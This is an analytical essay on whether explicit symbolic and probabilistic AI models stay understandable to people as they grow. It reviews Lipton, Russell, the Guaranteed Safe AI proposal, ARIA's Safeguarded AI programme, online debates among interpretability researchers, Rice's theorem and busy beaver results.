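# Do explicit symbolic and programmatic representations stay understandable to people as they grow?

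## The claim that explicit means understandable, and who relies on it

An explicit representation is a description of a system in symbols with defined meanings, such as program code, a set of logical rules, or a causal graph, which is a diagram of what influences what. The neural networks behind most current AI work differently. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers that came out of a training process, and nobody gave any single number a meaning. Many researchers therefore treat explicit systems as the understandable alternative, and several proposals for safe AI depend on that view. At small sizes the view is plainly right. Take an invented rule for issuing library cards:

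```
IF the applicant is under 16
AND no guardian has signed the form
THEN refuse the card
```

Anyone who reads English can predict that a fourteen-year-old with an unsigned form will be refused, explain the refusal to her, and change the age limit. These abilities give a workable test of comprehensibility, which a system passes if a person, given a specified amount of time and set of tools, can correctly predict, explain or change what it does.

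The same rule could be one of a million, each just as easy to read. One of the others might count a school's stamp as a guardian's signature. Another, which a different office added last week, might suspend all refusals during a reading campaign. The fourteen-year-old may then get her card, and someone who had studied only the three lines above would have wrongly predicted a refusal, even though they had read those lines correctly.

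A clerk can still look up which rules the program applied to this girl, and there may be only four. That list is a local explanation, which tells people why the system gave one particular output. Global understanding means knowing how the system behaves over all its inputs, including how its parts interact. A lawyer needs it to be sure that no combination of circumstances gets an applicant a card that the law forbids. As the program grows, local explanations can stay short even when nobody can understand the whole system any more.

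The phrase "a million rules" also covers difficulties that grow at different speeds. The number of parts is the mildest. At ten seconds a rule, one person could read a million rules in about 2,800 hours, or seventeen months of full-time work. Interactions are much worse, because a million rules form about 500 billion pairs, and at ten seconds a pair the same reader would need almost 700,000 years. Nobody would check every pair, since the rules in most pairs don't affect each other, but the reader has to know which pairs matter before skipping the rest.

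Rules are also harder to understand when many people write them, since two offices may mean different things by "guardian", and the reason for a rule is often known only to whoever wrote it. If the authors replace a fifth of the rules every year, a reader who finishes after seventeen months has studied a system that has since changed. A careful reader might find a million independent rules dull but manageable if one author wrote them and they never changed, yet could fail to understand a few hundred rules that keep overwriting each other's results.

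### Holding a model in one's head

Much of the confusion about readable models comes from using "transparent" for several properties at once. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguished three. A model has *simulatability* if a person can contemplate all of it at once or, more practically, can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. It has *decomposability* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when one node of a decision tree represents all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the procedure that learned the model. For a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, one can prove that training reaches a unique solution even on unseen datasets, but there was no such guarantee for deep neural networks.

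Rule lists and decision trees have a good reputation mostly because they are decomposable, meaning that each line can be read in plain words. Lipton argues that this does not make them simulatable, which would require that a person could work through the whole model in a reasonable time. People disagree about what counts as reasonable, but human cognition is so limited that their estimates can differ by only a few orders of magnitude, and models easily outgrow that range. He concludes that no rule system, tree or linear model is intrinsically interpretable, and that "unwieldy rule lists, and deep decision trees" could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

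Lipton argued this without testing any models on readers, but arithmetic supports him. A full decision tree with twenty levels of yes-or-no questions has just over a million endpoints, yet any one case passes through only twenty questions. Lipton noted this difference between the size of a tree and the length of one path, and suggested that simulatability may need two versions, one for each. Path length determines how hard it is to follow the explanation of a single case, while total size affects how hard it is to understand the whole tree. Each added level can double the tree's size but lengthens a path by only one question.

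Even decomposability doesn't guarantee that people will interpret each part correctly. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Someone who reads that weight alone may draw a clear but wrong conclusion. The library rule has the same weakness because its effect depends on other rules.

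Explicit systems of any size do keep one advantage, which is that they can log the rules they applied. Lipton separates transparency from explanations given after the fact, and he observes that people explain their own decisions in the second way, perhaps by a process quite distinct from the one that produced the decision. A program's log avoids this gap because it records the mechanism itself. The log helps explain individual decisions the program has made, but it helps much less with cases that nobody has run.

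### Russell's case for well-founded AI

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a textbook that over 1,500 universities use, has argued for building AI from components with defined meanings. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he named "well-founded AI" as one of four lines of research into systems that are safe by design. He meant systems that build on a "rigorous, decomposable semantic substrate", for instance logical or probabilistic knowledge systems, and that allow the "derivation of overall agent properties from well-defined components and composition structures". In plainer terms, the designer writes the system in a language whose statements have exact meanings, the system can be divided into parts, and someone can work out what the whole will do from those parts and how they fit together.

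Russell's reason is partly historical. He told the senators that for most of the field's existence, researchers broke intelligence into parts, implemented each one mathematically and combined them. They could generally predict what the result would do, and usually whether a change to the design would improve it. That changed with deep learning. He calls neural networks black boxes because their internals are "largely impossible to understand", even though their owners can inspect every number in them.

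That remark also weakens the argument that explicit systems are understandable just because people can inspect them. If access to every number in a network does not amount to understanding it, access to every line of a program might not either. Any advantage programs have in being understood must come from their defined meanings and rules of composition.

A small example in the slides *Safe AI* (Russell, 2023) makes it easy to believe that explicit representations can stay understandable as they grow. It models a Sybil attack, in which one dishonest person runs many accounts that vouch for each other. The model is a probabilistic program, a program whose random choices define how likely each outcome is. An honest person has exactly one login, while a dishonest person has a random number of them, typically large. If two logins do business and have the same owner, one recommends the other with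 probability 0.99. The program has only a handful of statements, and a reader who knows the notation can check each one against the English sentence it encodes.

In the slides, Russell adds that well-founded AI should rest on verified software, meaning software with a proof of correctness. But in an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, he says the term means that people can rigorously understand how the system works, and also "what it knows, what it wants, and what it will do". This is a stronger claim than the one in his Senate testimony. A computer could derive a safety property from ten million well-defined components without any person following the derivation. Such a system would meet the Senate definition but not the one in the interview. Russell seems to expect systems to meet both definitions, as the eight-line example about fake accounts does.

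### Guaranteed safe AI

The proposal that leans most visibly on human readers comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper with seventeen authors, among them Russell and the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio. They want AI systems to come with quantitative safety guarantees, and they build such a guarantee from three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world;
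- a *specification*, which defines the effects that are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or computes a bound on the probability that it fails.

One of their examples is a language model that translates programs from C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to be equivalent to the old one and free of certain kinds of security hole. The world model consists of constraints on the inputs and a description of what an attacker can and cannot do. The language model can remain a black box because the verifier checks its output, so it is the world model and the specification that have to be readable.

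How much a proof about a policy guarantees in the real world depends on how accurate the world model is. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues consider a policy that provably satisfies its specification over *n* steps, under a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. In the real world, the policy then satisfies the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, that bound is about 37 percent if ε is one in a thousand and 99.9 percent if ε is one in a million, though the proof is equally valid in both cases. Somebody has to justify the value of ε, so Dalrymple and colleagues want people to be able to trust the world model, which "ideally should be interpretable and understandable".

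They rank the ways of getting a world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the system |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking how much credence it gives to models from human science |
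| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps machine-made, "fully audited by human domain experts" |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law |
| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world |

In an audit, someone other than the builder checks whether a system does what it should. The definition of Level 3 doesn't limit the size of what the experts audit or specify what "fully" covers. An epidemiologist could approve the disease component of a large model and an economist the labour-market component, without either of them examining the variable that joins the two. Auditing is harder still when the world model is a distribution over many causal models, which Level 3 also permits.

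Engineers have written world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, and Dalrymple and colleagues think this route gives the best grasp of a model's assumptions. They doubt that it can work for modeling human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. For those, one route they suggest is to have language models write the world model as probabilistic programs. They say these programs may be "interpretable by default" if the language models learned from code by human programmers, or if some constraint keeps the programs easy to translate into natural language and back. They cite the paper on LILO for this, a system that builds a library of reusable functions and names them.

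The suggestion is cautious. The same passage places the resulting world model at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how far people audit it, so readable code would make the audit easier without replacing it. The authors expect predictive accuracy to be the main difficulty with this approach, and they seem less worried about whether anyone could read all the code.

A separate scale ranks specifications from 0 to 7. At Level 5, an AI system writes a specification out of parts "that are all human audited". This is decomposability in Lipton's sense, and it leaves open who examines the assembled whole. Only the proofs avoid this problem, because people can trust a proof of any length if they understand the small program that checks it.

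Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. One of their replies is that an AI that could reliably carry out elaborate dangerous plans would itself show that accurate world models are possible. This answers the objection as stated, but it doesn't support Level 3, because the dangerous AI's model could be accurate but unreadable.

The authors concede that interpretability and accuracy may fundamentally trade off in some cases. Many world models will have to include people, and the authors call it "dubious to presuppose" that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate; such a model would itself amount to a general artificial intelligence.

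Their remedy is a nondeterministic world model, which gives a set of possible behaviours for each person without predicting which one will occur. The verifier must show that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set. Suppose a delivery robot will reach a crossing in two seconds. A predictive model of the pedestrian beside it would have to account for her gaze, her habits and whether she is in a hurry. A nondeterministic model can allow her to move in any direction at up to three metres per second, which puts her within six metres of where she stands now. Anyone can read and criticise that assumption.

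The model stays readable because it specifies less about what people will do, but this makes the system either less useful or less safe. If the set of behaviours it allows for is large, hardly any useful policy passes the check and the robot waits at the kerb, while if the set is small, someone will eventually do something outside it and the guarantee will no longer hold. The compromise may be tolerable for people moving in a street, since there is a physical limit to their speed. It is much less clear what the set should contain when the system talks to people and must account for what they might do afterwards. The proposal reduces the problem by letting one system combine rigorous models of its sensors with weaker models of social life, but the guarantees are then weakest where the system deals with people.

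### Understood the way science is

In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, David Dalrymple (davidad) argues that people could understand a world model collectively, without any one person understanding all of it. The post is an early draft that he has since marked as largely outdated. Its "Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis" holds that it is feasible to train a world model that is accurate enough to help end the period of acute risk from AI and that could be "fully understood by a collection of humans", in the sense in which existing science is understood. He calls the hypothesis speculative, noting that MuZero, a game-playing program that plans with a learned model, was not trained to be interpretable. He still finds it much more plausible than extracting what a black-box system knows.

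The comparison with science reasonably lowers the standard for understanding, since chemists rely on chemistry even though none of them has checked all of it. But scientists have had generations to compress their theories and test them where fields meet. In davidad's plan, AI services would keep extending the model, and people would do something closer to code review, with a version-control system to track who has approved which piece and who defers to whom. That arrangement can handle many parts and many authors, but it is less clear whether it can handle interactions between the parts or the speed at which the services write.

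Under the post, davidad responds to the objection that people judge formal statements badly even at a few hundred lines. He offers three grounds for hope. The best formal descriptions might turn out to be very compact. AI assistants might help, although he warns that reading their summaries cannot replace understanding the formal text. And at Google, he says, at least three people have reviewed every one of several billion lines of code, and the code is highly reliable. The Google example is the most concrete, but it supports less than he needs, because it suggests only that many people reading small pieces can keep an enormous system working. Google's engineers can also run the code and fix what breaks, which is not an option for a world model meant to rule out a catastrophe beforehand.

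Dalrymple took these ideas to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, as the founding director of its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme has £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said the agency had called off its search for a team to develop specialised machine learning because ordinary frontier models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have many of the needed abilities. He has since become Technical Advisor, and Nora Ammann directs the programme, which runs to the end of 2027.

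In the May 2026 programme thesis *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann reports that £18 million was moved from machine learning to tools for formal modelling and verification. She also thinks an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" is less likely than before. ARIA dropped a planned funding round for control of physical systems, and the programme's applications now start with cybersecurity.

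Ammann wants new tools that store programs, specifications and proofs as structured objects for AI agents to query and edit in parallel, rather than as files for a person to read. These objects could potentially be several orders of magnitude larger than anything so far. As machines take over the proofs, trust "concentrates" in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people must "understand and audit carefully". How people can do this at scale is one of the programme's research questions. Ammann hopes for software that surfaces edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and directs reviewers to the decisions that need their attention. If that work succeeds, she expects a small team to be able to audit a much larger fleet of agents.

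## The argument over labels, size and structure

The experts who audit a world model in Dalrymple's plan might read variables with names like "infection rate", and would have to trust that each name is right. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of how abstractions form, argued in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) that symbolic models look readable mostly because of names like these.

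He starts from a small causal graph of the kind that the computer scientist Judea Pearl uses. The season affects how much it rains and how often somebody runs the sprinkler. Either rain or the sprinkler can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. All of this agrees with common sense, but the calculations never use the words. Wentworth points out that the same mathematics could describe his sleep, with the season affecting room temperature and exercise, both of them affecting how well he sleeps, and his sleep affecting the next day's work. Random strings would serve just as well:

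```
x7 depends on q2
m4 depends on q2
b9 depends on x7 and m4
k1 depends on b9
```

A computer would calculate exactly what it did before, but a person could no longer tell that the model is about a sidewalk.

Wentworth expects the objection that the graph was never meant to link words to things. He agrees, but replies that interpretability is about exactly this link. A typical success in interpreting a neural network would be finding a neuron that responds reliably and specifically to trees. The matching task for a symbolic model is to work out what each variable stands for with the labels covered up. He claims that people are no better at this than at interpreting neurons, and that a node labelled "tree" is just as hard to check as a neuron. He even suggests that we are lucky neural networks are winning, since nobody is tempted to think they know what an unlabelled node means.

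The argument assumes that interpretability consists entirely of that link. If the test is instead whether a person can predict, explain or change what a system does, people keep some of that ability even when the names are random strings. Someone who has never seen a sidewalk can tell from the four lines above that setting m4 by hand does not change x7, and that once b9 is known, q2 gives no further information about k1.

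Tan Zhi Xuan, who posts as xuan and was then a doctoral student in probabilistic programming at MIT, named the two abilities separately in the discussion under the post. A model has *structural interpretability* if a reader can understand its parts and how they combine. It has *naming interpretability* if the names correctly describe what the parts stand for. Wentworth's random strings remove naming interpretability but leave much of the structural interpretability.

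He also claims that the two kinds of system are equally hard to decipher, but he offers no experiment to support this. The claim would be false if people given an unlabelled causal graph and a neural network that did the same job could work out what the graph's variables mean much faster than they could decipher the network. Researchers have measured how much good names help people read source code, but they were not comparing unlabelled graphs with neural networks.

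### Where a name comes from

Some labels can be checked against their source. Alex Khripin, another commenter, observed that in older kinds of system a label usually has a simple source. "Season" may come from a calendar, and "sprinkler" from a landscaping schedule or a sensor on the valve, which an auditor can inspect. Deep learning tends to break this link between label and source for the sake of accuracy, since a trained network may learn to override the valve sensor when other evidence contradicts it. That could make the system more robust to a broken sensor, but it is hard to find out when the network will do it.

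This works well for variables that an instrument measures. It works less well for variables in the middle of a model, which stand for things no instrument measures, and a large learned model could consist mostly of those. Correct names on the inputs also don't show what the model does with them, as Lipton's flu example showed. According to KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015), it wasn't clear that deep networks are less interpretable than linear models for large data sets with highly correlated features.

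Khripin also described a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels. Anyone who reads the code can predict that it will fail in a deciduous forest in autumn, so he called it interpretable, though not robust. The reply to him, in support of Wentworth, was that the detector is not interpretable, because anyone who interprets it as detecting trees will be wrong. These arguments concern different properties, the clarity of the code and the accuracy of its name. A reader who trusts the name "tree detector" will make bad predictions, but having the code lets a reader discover that the name is false. Whether that advantage lasts as programs grow depends on how much code someone has to read before noticing the problem.

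### Five parts or a trillion

One reader objected that the title of Wentworth's post leaves out size. If a problem takes 5,000 unlabelled parameters in a neural network and only five in a probabilistic program, the reader argued, the program is obviously more interpretable. But if the network takes a quadrillion parameters and the program a trillion, the program may still be more interpretable on some literal level, but saying so is misleading because basically neither is interpretable.

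The program is a thousand times smaller in both cases. At ten seconds a parameter, the first job drops from fourteen hours to under a minute, and the second from about 317 million years to 317,000 years. The reader proposed a more modest title, to the effect that logical and probabilistic systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

All this assumes that the explicit model would be smaller, which another commenter doubted. The commenter expected flexible probabilistic programs to generally need about as many parameters as neural networks. In this view, large savings are possible only where people already understand the process well enough to constrain the model, as in a physics experiment, or where the data are so noisy that a simple model captures everything that can be learned from them. Settling the question would require counting the parts of an explicit model and a neural network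 that do the same large task equally well. If the counts were similar, size could no longer be an argument for explicit models.

Good names wouldn't make a model with a billion parts understandable. One commenter imagined magically turning a neural network into a Bayesian network, which is a graph of variables linked by probabilities, like the sprinkler example. It would have a billion nodes, each with an accurate description a few paragraphs long. The commenter guessed that if people needed 1,000 more units of interpretability before they could trust large models with critical decisions, this would provide between one and five. Those figures are too speculative to rely on. But at 200 words each, the descriptions alone would take a full-time reader more than 6,000 years, not counting the links between the nodes.

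A researcher in program synthesis (the automatic writing of programs) thought the sceptics were ignoring actual examples, and cited work by Osbert Bastani that approximates trained models with decision trees. A sceptic asked about a tree that approximated GPT-3. You could trace any decision back through the tree, but you would struggle to predict what it would do in a novel situation without running it. The researcher answered that tracing a decision is already an improvement over neural networks, and that the same complaint applies to any large software system. That is true, but it concedes much of the sceptic's point, because tracing a decision gives only a local explanation and the sceptic was asking for global understanding.

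### What a known procedure rules out

A Bayesian network comes with a standard procedure for drawing conclusions from it. One commenter thought this makes it much easier to inspect than a neural network, even if its contents are opaque. If researchers discovered that a neural network was running a known inference algorithm on an enormous Bayesian network, the commenter argued, that would be huge progress, even though they still wouldn't understand the Bayesian network itself. Anyone who builds the Bayesian network directly knows this much from the start. More generally, the commenter argued that any structure that limits how an AI thinks leaves less room for dangerous computation and less for people to inspect.

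The reply partly accepted this, but noted that a Bayesian network taken by itself has basically the same structure as a neural network. Both are circuits in which each part depends directly on only a few others.

The argument works only if the procedure rules out something that matters, and knowing the procedure is weak evidence that it does. A neural network also runs by a fixed procedure of multiplying, adding and applying a simple function, but knowing this isn't enough to predict what the network will do. Probabilities also don't prevent a model from containing hidden programs. A node's table can specify that the node is true exactly when both of its parents are true, which makes it a logic gate. With enough "and" and "not" gates, a learned Bayesian network could carry out any computation that a digital circuit of that size can, including planning. If an auditor found a planner hidden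 in one, the strong form of the argument would be wrong. A weaker form would still hold, because the graph would show which variables can affect each other directly, and the auditor could use this to narrow the search.

Even a tiny network can produce results that surprise a reader who knows the procedure. Suppose that the sprinkler runs on 30 percent of days, it rains on 30 percent, the two are independent, and the sidewalk gets wet if and only if at least one of them happens. The sidewalk is then wet on 51 percent of days. If it is wet today, the probability that the sprinkler ran is 0.3/0.51, or about 59 percent. If someone then mentions that it rained, that probability falls back to 30 percent, although the graph has no arrow between the rain and the sprinkler.

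A statistics newsletter, *April 2025 Digest* (2025), argues that inferences can rarely be written as a series of simple explanations, because conditioning on data couples all of a model's parameters, even in most simple models. *a framework to explain bayesian models* reports that the available tools were good at picking out the most important evidence but couldn't explain the intricate ways in which information moves through the network. So a person can read the whole graph and still be unable to follow the reasoning it supports.

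### Written or learned

Another commenter said that the key word in "deep learning" is "learning". A neural network is readable if someone chooses a meaning for each neuron in advance and designs the weights to fit. The rule about library cards, for instance, needs only one neuron. One input is 1 if the applicant is under 16, the other is 1 if no guardian has signed, and the card is refused if their sum is above 1.5. On this view, logical and causal models are considered readable mainly because people wrote the familiar ones by hand, not because of the formalism.

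Elsewhere in the discussion, Wentworth extended his argument to large human-written programs, admitting that this sounded "a bit troll-y". Their variables also come to differ from what they supposedly represent, and he thinks many ordinary bugs are examples of this. He expects the problem to be much worse in machine-generated systems of the same size. One reader objected that deep learning would then be less interpretable than logical systems after all. Wentworth answered that the comparison should be between systems that can solve the same problems. Hand-coded logical systems can't solve the problems that deep learning solves, he argued, and a logical system that could would also have to be generated automatically.

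If a model's origin makes it opaque, people should understand hand-written systems of almost any size but rarely understand learned ones, even when they are small. A hand-written program that its own maintainers can't understand would count against this, as would a learned program that strangers can predict and modify. Another commenter treated the difference as one of degree, depending on how far people specified each piece's job and reasoned about how the pieces fit together, rather than optimising the whole system end to end. This view allows for intermediate systems, in which people choose the pieces and a machine assembles them.

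### Byrnes, Tan and the model of everything

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at Astera, opened his exchange with Tan by granting that a probabilistic model might match a neural network while using fewer parts. But he thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) would still take millions, billions or trillions of parts, and that a model that large would be uninterpretable by default. He wrote that people who work on probabilistic programming seemed to disagree, and that he couldn't understand why.

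Tan, now an assistant professor at the National University of Singapore, replied that the middle way already works. In most applications of program synthesis, the designers choose building blocks that make sense to people, and the system can only combine those. Tan's best-known example is the model of handwritten characters that Brenden Lake and colleagues published in 2015, which represents a character as a small program for drawing it. The learner may produce a new program, but that program will consist of strokes and the relations between them.

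In Tan's other example, by Saad and colleagues, the programs describe how a quantity changes over time and are made of pieces such as a linear trend or a repeating cycle. To find out whether a series is likely to be periodic, an analyst can query the programs for a periodic piece without reading them from end to end.

Tan conceded that learned programs often have uninformative variable names, but hoped that language models could supply better ones, since researchers had begun using these models to make deliberately obscured code readable again. Tan thought that structural interpretability possibly reduces performance for low-level visual patterns, but not for things like furniture, which are visibly made of parts.

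Byrnes accepted all this about handwriting, but he was thinking of a program that models the whole world, from "tires are usually black" to the etiquette of wearing white after Labor Day to when it is worth trying a particular inequality in a mathematics problem. Such a program might be a billion times more complicated than the handwriting model, and he doubted that its structure would still make sense to anyone. He also asked how anyone would automatically put English labels on the intuitions that the physicist Edward Witten uses when he thinks about mathematics, or those of Martin Luther King writing a speech.

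A third participant, gwern, proposed a general law that any model simple enough to be interpretable is too simple to be useful. Tan answered with three counterexamples: Unity, a game engine that can be set up to model the physical world; RenderMan, Pixar's program for calculating how light forms an image; and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics. All three are large and useful, and Tan considers them far more interpretable than learned neural models, even if they are too complex for any one person to understand.

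The three programs refute gwern's law, which Byrnes agreed was an exaggeration, but they are much weaker evidence for Tan's proposal. People wrote these programs, and had to understand each piece well enough to add it. The programs also cover optics, mechanics and contagion, where scientists had already found compact theories. Tan acknowledged that program synthesis was only beginning to be able to do what those programmers did. The proposal therefore assumes that a machine extending such a model would keep to the kind of structure that people choose, and none of the three examples tests this. The assumption would be in doubt if learned programs became harder for outsiders to follow as they grew, even though they used only sensible building blocks.

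Byrnes's argument also has a weakness, because it holds only if heuristics that have no names and work only in combination make up a large share of what a general intelligence knows. A fact like "Tires are usually black" is easy to understand, and a hundred million such facts would make a very long catalogue that people could still understand. An explicit model that covered many unrelated subjects, and that newcomers could still correct without breaking it, would be evidence against his argument.

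Despite the tone of their argument, Byrnes agrees with Tan in ranking probabilistic programs above neural networks. But he objects to Tan treating this as good news, because he thinks the probabilistic approach leaves people in huge trouble and the neural one is even worse. If a system's safety requires people to understand it, the higher ranking doesn't help when both approaches fail that requirement.

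### Ruthenis's locally simple steps

In *Research Agenda* (2025), Thane Ruthenis argues that people could learn to read a symbolic model of the world, though he accepts that it would be vast. He hopes to build a process that automatically produces such a model, powerful enough to contain knowledge that people lack, such as a complete method for interpreting neural networks. He expects reading it to be like understanding "a vast complex codebase" combined with learning new physics from a textbook, which is hard work but something people know how to do.

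He offers the human mind as proof that such a thing can exist. Working memory holds very little, yet people can reason about cells and economies. They do it by chunking, which means understanding the parts first and then the whole in terms of the parts. They can also work from the whole down to a part. To judge how a geopolitical event affected an acquaintance's job, for example, you can go from the world economy to one corporation to one position in it, and ignore every other corporation. Each step is "locally simple", meaning it fits into working memory once you have taken the steps before it.

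Ruthenis infers that the world itself must have a structure that permits this. In the theory he draws on, the low-level parts of a system, x₁ to xₙ, are independent once its high-level state H is known:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | H) = P(x₁ | H) × … × P(xₙ | H)

For example, the readings of ten thermometers in a room rise and fall together. But if their errors are unrelated, someone who already knows the room's temperature learns nothing more about one reading from another. A compressor can therefore store the temperature once, followed by ten small errors.

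According to Ruthenis, the shortest lossless description of the universe would do this at every level and never store the same information twice. He therefore wants to compress a large, varied body of data and measure the length of the result in a language that people can read, such as Python. If an unfamiliar notation described the world better, the compressor would first have to define it in Python, as briefly as possible. Defining a neural network would take a lot of space because every parameter has to be written out, and a billion 16-bit parameters would add two gigabytes. A chain of short definitions should be far smaller. A reader could pick any term, follow its definition back to plain Python, and then work forwards again.

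In response to the long record of failure in symbolic learning, he says that searching through symbolic structures is a bad way to learn, but that any process can be used to find the model as long as the resulting model is symbolic.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that a short description is a readable one. One line of Python can define a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1, and engineers can build any digital circuit from copies of it. Each gate in a processor is simple given the gates that feed it, but nobody would find out what the processor does by tracing them one at a time. Engineers understand it through larger units, such as adders and registers, and the shortest description won't necessarily use the units engineers would choose. For example, a compressor might save a few characters by using a single constant, 12, for both the months in a year and the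 eggs in a box.

Ruthenis expects some mess of this sort and thinks practical tinkering could reduce it. He compares it to code golf, the game of writing the shortest possible program. Researchers have already built systems that compress their own code into libraries of functions, so we can check whether the shorter code is clearer.

Readability also depends on how many definitions a reader has to trace to understand a term. If every definition uses three others and plain Python lies ten levels down, a single term can lead back to 59,049 definitions at the bottom level alone. Shared definitions would reduce that number, perhaps enormously, and Ruthenis's claim about readability depends on that reduction. If the number of definitions behind a typical term keeps growing with the model, he would be wrong about readability even if he were right about compression.

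Wentworth's problem of linking symbols to things is also harder when what a symbol refers to changes over time. Ruthenis notes that the same data can stand for different things at different times, as the front page of an online newsletter does from one day to the next. A reader who has checked what a variable refers to may therefore have to check again later. Ruthenis says he has a solid conceptual grasp of this problem but no formal treatment yet.

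The sharpest criticism in the comments was of his claim that people can already read their own world models, which one critic called very false. Someone who rides a bicycle or touch-types can't read off how they do it, and if they could, switching to the other hand should be much easier than it is. People with good eyesight still have to learn to paint, and people speak grammatically for years before anyone teaches them the rules.

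Ruthenis granted that people don't have full access to their own minds, but noted that they can consciously recall and reason with concepts such as cats, trees and grammar. This conscious part of the mind includes every product of science and technology. If people understood a superhuman model only as well as they understand themselves, he argued, they would still gain a great deal of new knowledge.

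The critic replied that science is a biased sample because it is a collective effort, and so can build only on steps that one person can explain to another. Steps that happen inside one person's head, such as a researcher's taste in problems, are often opaque even to that person. This seems the stronger argument, because textbooks contain only the knowledge that somebody managed to write down, and we can't judge from them how much was left out. The critic guessed, "with huge uncertainty", that confining a system to what people can read would lose about four generations of progress, so that a readable model drawn from a GPT-10 would be about as useful as a GPT-6.

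That guess could be far off in either direction, and nobody in these debates had the means to correct it. Wentworth, Tan, Byrnes and Ruthenis were all reasoning about models much larger than any that a person had tried to read to test such a guess, and none of them timed a reader working with a model. Logic alone can show that a billion clear definitions may be obscure together, but not whether a person who wants to change one of them must first read sixty others or sixty thousand.

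## Mathematical limits on what can be read from a program or a rule set

The participants in that debate had no measurements, but mathematicians had long since settled part of the question by proof. In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice considered questions about behaviour whose answer is yes for some programs and no for others. He proved that no procedure can answer any such question correctly for every program by examining its text. The theorem doesn't cover questions about the text itself, such as whether it contains the word "guardian", which a simple search can answer.

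The earlier library card example shows why. Suppose a checker could correctly tell, for any program, whether it could ever issue a card to a child without a signature. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P and then issues a card to a ten-year-old without a signature. The new program breaks the rule if P eventually stops, but never reaches that step if P runs for ever. The checker would therefore reveal whether P stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

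The theorem still allows people to prove things about one particular program. It also allows a checker that accepts every program as input, if the checker may sometimes answer "don't know" or raise a false alarm. And a designer can choose a restricted language in which every program stops and a computer can answer any question about a program's behaviour. If-then rules over twenty yes-or-no facts, with each rule applied once, are an example, because a computer can try all 1,048,576 combinations of facts.

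In this respect, an ordinary feed-forward neural network is easier to analyze in principle than a Python program. The network takes a fixed number of steps on any input, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it. The obstacle is practical, because there are far too many inputs to try. The theorem doesn't apply to a sufficiently restricted language, whether or not its symbols mean anything to people.

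### Small programs that nobody can predict

Even short programs can be hard to understand. The best evidence comes from Turing machines, which are about the simplest programs there are. A machine moves along a tape of 0s and 1s and is always in one of a few states. The state and the symbol on the current square determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. The complete table for a five-state machine has ten entries, one for each combination of state and symbol.

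In 1962 Tibor Radó asked how many steps an *n*-state machine can take on a blank tape and still stop. The maximum is called the busy beaver number S(*n*), and by 1983 mathematicians had the first four values: 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps, but for decades nobody could prove that this was the maximum.

An online collaboration, made up mostly of people without academic posts, released the proof of the fifth Busy Beaver value in spring 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how the proof establishes whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops. Coq, a program that checks every logical step of a proof, has verified it. General methods dealt with all but thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of the thirteen settles into a repeating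 pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. Another is a program with ten entries, and its Coq proof is almost 7,000 lines long.

Methods that nobody had to tailor to these programs worked on almost all of them, which is encouraging in one way. But a program's length did not predict how much work it would take.

With six states, mathematicians are stuck. The machine they call Antihydra does the same thing as this program, adapted from a version on the collaboration's website, bbchallenge:

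```
number = 8
score = 0
while score >= 0:
    if number is even: add 2 to score
    otherwise: subtract 1 from score
    add half of number to number, rounding the half down
```

The numbers run 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202 and so on. The program stops if it ever meets more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones, and nobody knows whether it will. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra*, people have simulated 2³⁸ rounds, by which time the score was above 2³⁷. If odd and even numbers came up like fair coin flips, the chance P(*n*) of ever falling from a score of *n* to −1 would satisfy

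P(*n*) = ½ P(*n* − 1) + ½ P(*n* + 2), which gives P(*n*) = ((√5 − 1)/2)ⁿ⁺¹.

From a score of 2³⁷, that probability is a decimal point followed by more than 28 billion zeros. But each number determines the next, and nobody has proved that the sequence behaves like coin flips. The difficulty resembles that of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The conjecture dates from the 1930s and remains unproved.

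Antihydra was still an open problem at the end of October 2026. At that date, the main list in BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* had 1,303 undecided six-state machines, or 608 if equivalent machines are counted once. In 1990 Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state value. Blanchard and colleagues know he was wrong, but they make the same prediction for six states.

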